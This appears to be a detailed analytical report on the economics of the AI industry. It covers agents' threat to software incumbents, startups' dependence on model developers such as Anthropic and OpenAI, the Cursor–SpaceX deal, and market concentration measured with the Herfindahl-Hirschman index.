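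It is unclear whether the $234 billion covers one year or several. Gartner forecasts that the whole application market will be worth $812.6 billion in 2030, according to 钛媒体. The $234 billion would be 29% of that, not 20%, so either it covers more than one year or the two forecasts use different definitions. Even if the 2030 market lost the full $234 billion, spending would still be about 50% higher than in 2024. The industry could therefore grow even if the estimate is right, while some companies shrink badly.

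### Are these systems more than databases?

Defenders of the established software companies argue that the screens employees see are the least important part of the software. An agent refunding a customer, for example, needs the order history and its approval limit, which might be $500 or only $50. The refund must also go through the payment system and into the accounts, with a record of who authorised it in case an auditor asks. A software professional told 第一财经 that these connections, permissions, compliance rules and old records are much harder to copy than code.

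Companies' use of AI fits this argument. In a survey by the software company BetterCloud, 46% of customer support departments were using or testing independent agents, compared with 17% of finance and purchasing departments and 10% of legal departments. Salespeople often use AI to research customers, but fewer than a fifth let it do most or all of the work of maintaining customer records. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 88% of respondents said they used their customer records system at least as much as a year before. Agents may even make these systems more valuable by filling in records that salespeople neglect.

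The opposing argument is that companies will keep their records but probably won't keep paying so much for the software that holds them. If employees ask an agent for what they need, they may never open Salesforce. The program then works as a database that the agent reads and updates, which is worth much less than $150 a month for each employee. Gartner expects agents to make some software "invisible" and thinks a good interface will no longer set a product apart.

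Fin also works with other companies' customer service software, which shows how a newcomer can avoid replacing the old system. The company that owns the records still sells some seats, while Fin charges for the work it does.

Agents may also lower switching costs. 钛媒体 cites estimates that agents can cut the time needed to design and build a large company's new business system from 6–9 months to 2–3, and the work of preparing staff training by about 90%. The article treats this as good news for established vendors, whose customers have put off moving to newer versions. But it would also make moving to a competitor cheaper, since old records and permissions protect a vendor only while they are hard to move.

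Some vendors have begun to charge for access by outside agents. ServiceNow's Action Fabric lets these agents read its data and carry out tasks, and measures how often they do so to bill the customer. Salesforce is connecting its sales and marketing tools to ChatGPT and looking for ways to charge by use. It also works closely with Anthropic. Salesforce owns shares in Anthropic and expects to pay it about $300 million in 2026 to use its models.

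In the earlier example, the vendor could recover its lost profit by charging a rival's agent 24 cents per resolution, as long as providing access cost it almost nothing. That is about a quarter of Fin's price per resolution. Customers might accept such a charge if leaving the vendor took a year. If an agent could move their records and permissions in a few weeks, the vendor could not charge much more than the price of an ordinary database.

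## Can AI startups keep their customers when their suppliers compete with them?

Agents like Fin need access to records that other firms hold. They also need a model, and most application startups buy theirs from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer can raise its prices, copy the startup's product or sell directly to the startup's customers. Competition between startups and their suppliers has gone furthest in coding, where the startup Cursor overtook Microsoft and then sold itself to SpaceX for $60 billion. By the time of the sale, two developers of the models Cursor relied on were selling competing tools.

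### The squeeze on a startup's margin

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, lists what Anthropic charged for three of its models in autumn 2026. Suppose a startup sells a coding assistant for $40 a month. For the average subscriber, the model reads five million tokens a month, mostly existing code, and writes half a million.

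| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Monthly model cost | Left from $40 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $15 | $25 | 63% |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $30 | $10 | 25% |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $75 | −$35 | −88% |

Discounts for text that the model reads repeatedly would lower these costs, but the startup still has to pay its staff from what is left after paying for the model. If Anthropic raised the price of Opus by 20%, the startup would keep $4 per subscriber instead of $10. If subscribers gave the assistant twice as much work at the old Opus price, the startup would lose $20 on each of them. Heavy users can cost far more. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts large customers' spending on Anthropic's models at $500 to $2,000 per engineer a month, though the site's figures are hard to check.

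The startup could charge for usage instead of charging a flat fee. It would then lose less on heavy users, but customers would see how much of their bill was for the model and might consider buying it directly from Anthropic.

Anthropic can also afford to sell a similar tool for less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the tokens the startup buys for $30 cost Anthropic about $4.40 to produce. At a price of $20 a month, Anthropic would keep about $15.60 and the startup would lose $10. The ratio is an average across all of Anthropic's products and may leave out some costs of a sale, so Anthropic's cost advantage could be smaller.

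### Coding tools: from Copilot to Codex

In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previewed Copilot, an assistant that used an OpenAI model to suggest the next lines of a program. In January 2023 Stratechery described Copilot as an example for Microsoft's office programs to follow, because it helped people without annoying them.

Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere, also began by completing lines of code. It let programmers choose between models from several AI developers, and it gradually moved towards agents that carry out whole tasks. In November 2025 Anysphere said its annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $1 billion.

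The model developers then entered the market themselves. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which reads a customer's code, edits files, and runs tests. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex, in April and a version that runs in the cloud in May. By June 2025, Thompson judged that both Cursor and the model developers' tools had overtaken Copilot.

Claude Code's annualised revenue was more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's total, according to AI Tool Briefing. The site adds that reports in the spring put the share at 50% to 60%. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so a 50% share would mean Claude Code's revenue had grown about ninefold in three months. Unnamed reports are not enough evidence for growth that fast.

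OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic later in 2026. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, which makes personnel software, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October the two had swapped places, which The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* attributes to OpenAI's lower prices.

| Tool | Owner | Launch | Evidence of size |
|---|---|---|---|
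| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 2021 | 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, according to Microsoft |
| Cursor | SpaceX, since August 2026 | 2023 | Over $1 billion of annualised revenue in November 2025 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | February 2025 | Over $2.5 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 |
| Codex | OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI's models overtook Anthropic's at Rippling between May and October 2026 |

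These figures measure different things on different dates, so they don't establish how the four tools rank today. But they show that Copilot kept a large business after losing its lead. Its paying subscribers had increased by 75% in a year.

#### Why Cursor sold itself

Cursor began working with SpaceX's AI division in April 2026. In June the two companies signed a binding agreement for SpaceX to buy Anysphere, Cursor's maker, with SpaceX shares. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) dates the agreement to a few days after SpaceX's record share sale. When the deal closed on August 14, Cursor (2026) said it would now have the computing power to build "stronger models that are also more economical to run". Cursor would have had less need for this if it had been comfortable with its suppliers' prices. The $60bn price also shows that a startup can be extremely valuable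 while it depends on competitors for its models.

Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was not confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The decision also excluded future models, so Cursor could not offer GPT-6 Astra under the contract when OpenAI released it in September.

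OpenAI had a commercial motive as well, because Cursor users who want its models may move to Codex. But it had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and Codex had competed with Cursor for sixteen months of that time, so the change of owner probably mattered. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after such a change. A clause like this makes a startup less attractive to any buyer its supplier distrusts, which weakens the startup's position when it wants to sell itself.

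Cursor's users can still connect their own OpenAI accounts. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not replace everything, because several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on models that Cursor itself supplies. Users who connect their own accounts also start paying OpenAI directly.

Anthropic has a reason to be more careful with Cursor. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis, under a contract that runs until May 2029. SpaceX now needs good models for Cursor and Anthropic needs SpaceX's computers, so each could hurt the other.

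### Was Microsoft counter-positioned against, or outbuilt?

Microsoft lost customers mostly because Cursor and the model developers built better products. It already sold Copilot by subscription, and Thompson observed in 2023 that charging for extra AI features fitted its business model perfectly. Its code editor was free, and Anysphere had built Cursor from that editor's public code. A customer who moved from the old Copilot to a better one would have kept paying Microsoft, so the company had little cannibalization to fear. By the threshold for copying, Microsoft should have responded almost as soon as customers began to leave.

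A weaker argument for counter-positioning is that offering agents would have cost Microsoft more than Cursor. An agent that works on a task for an hour uses far more computing power than a tool that completes a line of code, and Microsoft had millions of subscribers on cheap flat plans, while Cursor started with hardly any. But Microsoft could have charged more for agents, as Anthropic does with plans at $100 and $200 a month.

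Henderson and Clark's account of firms that copy badly may fit better. A tool that completes lines and an agent that carries out tasks both combine a model, an editor and the customer's code. The completion tool has to respond almost instantly and needs only the nearby code, while the agent can take longer but has to find the right files and check its own work. A team that had spent years making suggestions faster could easily have worked on the wrong problem, but nobody has shown that GitHub's engineers did.

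Microsoft also had less reason to worry than most incumbents. It owns a large part of OpenAI and sells Claude through its cloud, so it still earns some money when a programmer leaves Copilot for Codex or Claude Code.

### What keeps a law firm with its supplier?

New tools are harder to sell to lawyers than to programmers, who can try one in an afternoon. The two best-known legal AI startups, Harvey and Legora, had a combined valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026). They advertise with celebrities and at baseball stadiums. LawFuel thinks the AI developers will collect "the rent" whichever startup wins. The valuations show only that investors expect the startups to keep their customers.

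Anthropic now sells a product for lawyers, Claude for Legal. Spellbook, a startup that uses AI to review contracts, responded by moving much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic lost some sales, but Spellbook still competes with Claude for Legal, and OpenAI could launch a competing product too.

The time needed to switch could keep a law firm with a startup that charges more than Anthropic. Suppose the startup charges $100 a month per lawyer. Anthropic's business plan starts at $20 a month per user plus the cost of tokens. If the tokens cost $30, the firm would save $50 a month per lawyer by switching. If moving its material, testing the new tool and retraining took five hours of each lawyer's time, at $150 an hour, the firm would need fifteen months to recover the $750. If switching took one hour, it would need three months.

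The number of hours depends on where the firm keeps its knowledge. Its lawyers check contracts against a playbook of terms the firm will accept. The firm can give Claude a written playbook in minutes, but leaving takes much longer if much of the playbook exists only as settings and corrections that lawyers have made inside the startup's product over several years. A firm may also prefer a tool whose mistakes its lawyers have learned to catch, since one bad clause can cost far more than $50 a month.

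Claude for Legal is too new for renewal figures to show whether startups can keep their customers. The most useful evidence will come from firms that signed with a startup before Anthropic's product existed and have to decide whether to renew.

### Which defences hold?

Some of a startup's defences, most clearly using several models, protect it from its suppliers without giving customers a reason to stay. Using several models helps the startup negotiate, especially now that OpenAI is competing on price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. But Rippling's engineers switched easily, and a startup's customers can do the same without the startup.

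Spreading work across suppliers may even make a supplier compete harder. In the earlier example, Anthropic earns $25.60 a month from a subscriber who uses only Opus through the startup and $15.60 from one who buys Anthropic's own assistant for $20, so it has no reason to lure the startup's subscribers away. If the startup sends half of its work to other developers, Anthropic earns only $12.80 per subscriber through the startup and would earn more by selling its assistant directly.

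Startups also face a cost when they switch models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical market in which a firm builds an application on one developer's model and a second developer enters later. As the firm gains experience, it learns how the first model behaves and where it fails, so adapting that model becomes cheaper. If this knowledge is of little use with another model, the firm is partly locked in.

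If the firm learns little that is specific to the developer's AI model, the developer charges a high fee while it can and then lets the firm leave. If the firm learns a great deal, the developer starts with a low fee, because heavy early use makes the firm stay and pay later. A startup should therefore be wary of generous introductory prices and should keep its tests and instructions in a form that works with any AI model. The economic model has only one application firm, so it doesn't cover a developer that competes for the same users.

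Xu and colleagues also examine a merger between the developer and the application firm. The merger removes the fee that the application firm pays the developer, but it commits the application to the developer's model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merged firm gains when experience with its own model matters a lot and can lose when it matters little. SpaceX has not limited Cursor to one model, but OpenAI's withdrawal moves Cursor closer to that.

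Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection from high prices. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Suppose the startup in the earlier example could do 70% of its work on such a model at a quarter of the cost of Opus. Its monthly model cost would fall from $30 to $14.25, and its gross margin would rise from 25% to 64%. American companies also host newer Kimi models for customers who want their data to stay in the United States.

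Open-weight models can help even startups that don't use them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that even with a small market share, these models limit what developers can charge. That should hold for routine work, but less so for the hardest tasks, where the best open-weight models are some months behind. Competitors can download the same model, so it gives a startup's customers no reason to stay.

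Data from use comes closer to creating a switching cost. A coding startup can see which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and use this to improve its product. An improvement that reaches every customer equally makes the product better but doesn't make it harder to leave. Customers lose something by switching only if the product has learned about them in particular, as with the law firm's playbook. Data that improves the product for everyone is also unlikely to set a startup apart for long, because Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar information from their own coding tools.

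Deep integration with a customer's records and permissions is a startup's strongest defence, and it protects Salesforce in much the same way. However, these connections are becoming easier to copy. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard way for programs to give AI models access to their tools and data. A startup that builds its connections on this standard saves work, but some of those connections may then also work with Anthropic's own model, Claude.

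Speed gives a startup time to build the other defences. Rivals took about four years to clearly overtake Copilot, whereas Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue a year after its launch. A startup that stays a few months ahead can keep winning new customers, but once it falls behind, only switching costs will keep the customers it has.

### When the challengers become platforms

OpenAI and Anthropic began as challengers to the largest technology firms. They are now platforms themselves, since thousands of companies build products on their models. They also sell a growing number of finished products. Anthropic offers Claude Code and tools for documents, slides, design and software security, and it runs customers' agents for $0.08 an hour plus the price of tokens. OpenAI sells Codex and ChatGPT Work.

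Anthropic updated its share prospectus on November 2, 2026, with third-quarter results. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic's way of counting revenue makes its total look larger than those of companies that report net figures, so comparisons with OpenAI need care. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude and the provider keeps $20, the gross figure is $100 and the net figure is $80.

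Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage charges made up 79% of revenue and subscriptions 21%. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, and they accounted for 74% of that year's revenue. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its biggest customers. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue over the nine months but 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half.

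However, model developers evidently have trouble creating switching costs too. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or cancel at short notice. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several versions of Opus and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up again. Price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

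Anthropic has promised to buy far more than its customers have promised to buy from it. By November its commitments for computing power and leases had reached about $895 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate danger, but it needs its revenue to keep growing. Kahn reports that it now offers lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years.

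OpenAI has depended even more heavily on one supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment commentary, finds that Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue in OpenAI's accounts and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Startups that depend on OpenAI therefore depend indirectly on its cloud suppliers, which sell their own AI applications.

These costs help explain why developers compete with their customers. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *What happens when AI companies compete with customers?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution article, argues that developers expand into applications to recover what they spend on infrastructure. A developer could then give competing startups worse service, restrict their access or cut them off.

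Anthropic has a good reason to limit how far it competes with companies that build on Claude, because they pay some of the usage charges that make up most of its revenue. Compaq hesitated for years over a similar risk involving its dealers, but Anthropic has gone ahead and accepted losses such as Spellbook's business. A single product for lawyers puts only a small part of Anthropic's revenue at risk, so the same choice could make sense in one profession after another.

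The Brookings article suggests a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, though it describes new protections as unlikely soon and expresses doubt that existing competition law can deal with the problem. Such a rule could stop a developer from cutting off one startup while serving another on the same terms. It would do much less about the squeeze on margins, because in the earlier example every startup could pay the same $30 for its tokens while Anthropic's own assistant still cost only $4.40 to run.

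## How concentrated are the markets for chips, cloud, models and assistants?

How much a model developer can charge a startup depends on how many other developers the startup could buy from. The same is true of what cloud companies can charge developers for computing, and what chipmakers can charge cloud companies. One company dominates chips and three dominate cloud computing. Model developers face more competition, but American authorities would probably still class their market as highly concentrated. Good figures on market share are scarce in AI, especially for models, so it matters what each figure counts.

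### How to calculate concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results, which gives extra weight to large firms. The index is close to zero when a market has many small firms and reaches 10,000 when it has only one.

The table shows four imaginary firms that sell AI answers. Firm D charges six times as much as the others.

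| Firm | Share of usage | Squared | Price per answer | Share of revenue | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1,600 | $1 | 26.7% | 711 |
| B | 30% | 900 | $1 | 20% | 400 |
| C | 20% | 400 | $1 | 13.3% | 178 |
| D | 10% | 100 | $6 | 40% | 1,600 |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | | 2,889 |

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so an HHI of 3,000 is equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized firms. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 US merger guidelines, defines a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. A market with five equal-sized firms is above this threshold, at 2,000, and a market with six is below it, at 1,667.

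If C bought D, the HHI by usage would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A high HHI is not illegal by itself, but the guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The firms can try to prove otherwise.

D is the smallest firm in the table by usage but the largest by revenue. The index is nearly the same on both measures, so two studies could report similar concentration and disagree about which firm is largest. Counting users creates another problem, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted as a user of each. The shares can then add up to more than 100%, in which case the index has no clear meaning.

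The result also depends on which firms belong to the same market. Suppose A and B sell only to translators, while C and D sell only to programmers. A translator then has two suppliers instead of four. The HHI by usage is 5,102 for translators and 5,556 for programmers, although no firm has gained or lost a customer.

Finally, the index treats every firm as independent. It counts Google and Anthropic as two separate competitors even though Google owns part of Anthropic.

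### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to figures from Gambacorta and Shreeti that the OECD repeats in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the data-centre GPU market. A 90% share gives an HHI of at least 8,100, and a 98% share at least 9,604.

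Both figures are old and leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, which are not GPUs. If those chips now do a quarter of all AI computing and Nvidia's do 98% of the rest, Nvidia's share is about 74% and the HHI is still at least 5,400.

A new chip company faces high fixed costs, years of development and customers whose software already runs on Nvidia's products. Korinek and Vipra add that chip manufacturing and the equipment it uses are also near-monopolies. In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas still considered computing power the most important bottleneck (*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*).

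Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023. That combined share is enough to make the market highly concentrated, however the three divided it. The concentration index would be lowest if they had equal shares of about 24.7%, and those shares alone would bring it to 1,825.

The three providers' shares have since become more equal. In the quarter to September 2026, Amazon Web Services took 42% of their combined cloud revenue, Azure 30% and Google Cloud 28%. A year earlier, the split was about 47%, 32% and 21%. If the three had 74% of the whole market in both years, their contribution to the HHI fell from about 2,010 to 1,890. These figures are rough because Google's cloud revenue includes its office programs.

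Large new suppliers are also appearing. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic alone brings in about 3% as much as the three leaders earn from the cloud. But switching costs still protect the leaders, and the OECD worries that they could use this protection to favour their own AI products, for example by bundling them with storage.

### Why the model market might end up with few developers

Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30% and Google had 7%. These shares contribute 2,470 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the figure to 4,810.

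Korinek and Vipra argue that high training costs favour large developers. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, so a large developer can spread the cost over more sales. It can also sell the same model to programmers, hospitals and travel agents. They cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that such spending had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would need nearly $4 billion of computing.

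Rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support, unless the market grows at least as fast. Suppose developers together earn $20 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $4 billion a year on training. The market can then support five developers. If training costs triple and earnings only double, there is room for three, but if earnings grow fivefold, there is room for eight. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

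They also point to a scarcity of text and experienced researchers, which developers need in addition to computing power. The largest platforms have their own data, while more and more websites are closed to newcomers. One study they cite found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Few researchers know how to build leading models, and those who do prefer to work where they will have the most computing power.

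A market "tips" when one firm gets far enough ahead that its lead starts to grow by itself, as happened in web search and social media. Social networks tip partly because people want to be where their friends are. Korinek and Vipra think this matters much less for AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. User data helps improve models but isn't the main source of their quality. Habit, however, protects the leader in both social networks and AI.

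AI markets could also tip toward one developer because whoever has the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one. If this speeds up the developer's work more than the growing difficulty of progress slows it down, competitors fall further behind with each new model.

Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company works in several layers. A company that owns both a cloud service and a model could refuse to serve other developers, or serve them badly. They warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, could "strangle" OpenAI in this way. They acknowledge that integration can also lower prices. When a chip designer, a cloud company and a developer are separate, each adds its own profit margin, and a combined firm may earn more by charging less and selling more.

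### More developers reached the front

The final version of Korinek and Vipra's paper describes a very different market from the one in their first draft. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. When people compared answers from two models, the top-ranked model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

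The OECD found that the number of developers at what it calls the AI economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André et al., 2025) introduced this measure. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. For example, if one model scores 60 on a set of tests and costs $1, a model that scores 55 and costs $2 is not on the frontier, but one that scores 30 and costs 5 cents can be.

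A developer can therefore be one of the eight without having one of the eight best models, and the count doesn't show whether anyone buys these developers' models. Eight firms with equal market shares would give an HHI of 1,250, but nothing suggests that these eight have equal shares. The finding does show that customers have more good offers to choose from. Models tend to stay on the frontier for only a few months, so a developer that stops improving its models will soon lose its place.

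No single firm has taken over the model market, probably because following the leading developers has been much cheaper than leading. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares estimated training costs of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China. Such estimates usually leave out failed experiments, and the two models are not equally capable, but the 63-fold difference would still be large if the estimates were far off. Demand has also grown quickly. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimates that business spending on AI grew more than fivefold in 2026.

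AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so part of the feedback that Korinek and Vipra described already exists. It has not yet put one developer far ahead of the others. OpenAI overtook Anthropic among Rippling's engineers within five months, and Microsoft reduced its control over OpenAI instead of using it to stifle the company.

Korinek and Vipra were right about some of the pressures, though. They think rising training costs helped push Inflection, Adept and Character.AI into their deals with larger firms, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Profit margins have also changed. In 2024 many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue. It needs much of the rest for training, but a developer facing many close substitutes could not normally charge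 so far above its running costs.

The OECD still calls the model market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few large firms dominate it. It is also concerned that developers might offer their most capable models only to selected partners, which would give those partners an advantage in their own industries.

### What customers do when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of AI models through one connection. It publishes each model's prices and usage, which most sellers keep secret. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used this data to study how companies buy and sell AI. A 2025 working paper with the same title, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, gives more detail and adds records from Microsoft's Azure. Fradkin also works for Amazon, and Tadelis works for Microsoft.

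#### Entry

Between January and December 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. Of the 85 developers, 75 made open-weight models and ten made closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. The number with closed models had not changed since April.

Open-weight models create a second kind of competition, among the companies that run them for customers. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts, including these companies, in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Fourteen open-weight models were available from at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one seller.

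Even so, prices for the same open-weight model varied widely between hosts. When a host cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by only about 1.1%, far less than would be expected if customers saw the hosts as interchangeable. Some hosts are faster or more reliable, and customers may need longer to react than the study's day-to-day comparisons allow.

#### Prices

Estimates of how far model prices have fallen range from fivefold to a thousandfold, because they answer different questions.

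| Source | What it follows | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, over two years | About 1,000-fold |
| Du | Cost of equal quality, early 2023 to late 2025 | 99.3%, or about 140-fold |
| OECD | Index of all language models, adjusted for quality, January 2024 to April 2026 | Nearly 80%, or about fivefold |

The thousandfold fall in price saves money only for customers still content with GPT-4's quality, and most moved on to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid for input text stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. The OECD adds that agents use many more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

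Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead usually release a better one at the same price. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models. Closed models therefore compete mainly on quality, which a list of prices would not show.

Du finds that the prices of the most expensive models show almost no downward trend, and takes this as a sign of market power. But Du defines this group as models that cost more than $5 per million tokens. A model whose price fell below $5 would leave the group, so the definition partly explains the lack of a downward trend.

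#### The discount on open-weight models

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but customers still sent most of their work to closed models. The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programmers.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers might pay ten times as much because the tests miss differences that matter in real work, or because customers care about privacy, support and a familiar brand. Lisk (2026), using OpenRouter data up to February 2026, found that open models competed mainly with other open models, and closed models with other closed ones. If so, a price cut by one open-weight developer mostly hurts other open-weight developers.

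This pattern has since changed. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens in a snapshot from the first half of 2026. Their share of spending must be much lower, because closed models cost more. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average and cost six times as much as open ones, which would have given them about 96% of spending. If that price ratio still holds, the 31% of tokens that closed models handled in the 2026 snapshot would account for about 73% of spending.

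#### Turnover and loyalty

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the most usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, but none of them had existed in February.

However, customers switch models more often than they switch developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly all its early usage came from customers who had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and other developers' models lost hardly any usage.

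The study's evidence on using several models comes from Azure, where the share of companies using more than one in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies used a single model for over 90% of their AI work, so they were probably trying out the others. OpenAI's were also the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a company that used two models may well have been using two of OpenAI's.

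*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. The two results can both be true, because a small app developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code, while a large company on Azure may first need approval from its lawyers and security staff.

#### Concentration by type of work

Measured concentration on OpenRouter also depends heavily on how the market is defined. The HHI was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was much lower for all work together, because different developers lead in different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues stress that these categories are not necessarily markets in the legal sense. A translator can use a model that is popular with programmers, so translators have more choice than an HHI of 8,000 suggests.

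#### Whom these buyers don't represent

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all use of large language models. Azure's service for AI models processed about as many tokens in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers of apps and websites, and many work at young companies. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage, and role-play, in which people talk to fictional characters, about 15%. The data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts, and companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

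These omissions probably make the market look more fluid than it is. People choose OpenRouter because it makes switching between models easy, so they are more likely to switch than a bank with a three-year contract. OpenRouter is good evidence of what happens when switching is easy, but its market shares are weak evidence about the other 99% of usage.

### Has the model market's HHI really halved?

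Du calculates that the HHI of the market for using language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. In these figures, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is "self-correcting toward competitive equilibrium" and that competition authorities have less reason to hurry.

The direction of Du's estimates is plausible, since every other source also shows OpenAI facing more competition than in 2023, but the exact figures deserve little confidence. Du used the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026, a database of training costs and technical details, and 62 past prices, none of which show how much anyone bought. Du acknowledges that the market shares rest on indirect indicators but does not explain what they were.

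DeepSeek's 13% is believable as a share of usage but much less so as a share of revenue. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens for its reasoning model, R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for its own, o1. At those prices, DeepSeek had to handle about 27 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

An error of ten percentage points in the share of the leader, OpenAI, would also move the HHI by several hundred points. If OpenAI's true share in 2026 were 44% and the others shrank in proportion, the HHI would be about 2,610. If its share were 24% and the others grew in proportion, the HHI would be about 1,810.

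Du's label for an HHI of 2,086, "moderately concentrated", is out of date. Paul Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, explains that the earlier guidelines used this label for an HHI between 1,500 and 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market to 1,800, where it had been from 1982 to 2010. By the current standard, Du's estimate and both of the alternatives with a ten-point error describe a highly concentrated market. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cautions that courts may give market structure less weight than the authorities do.

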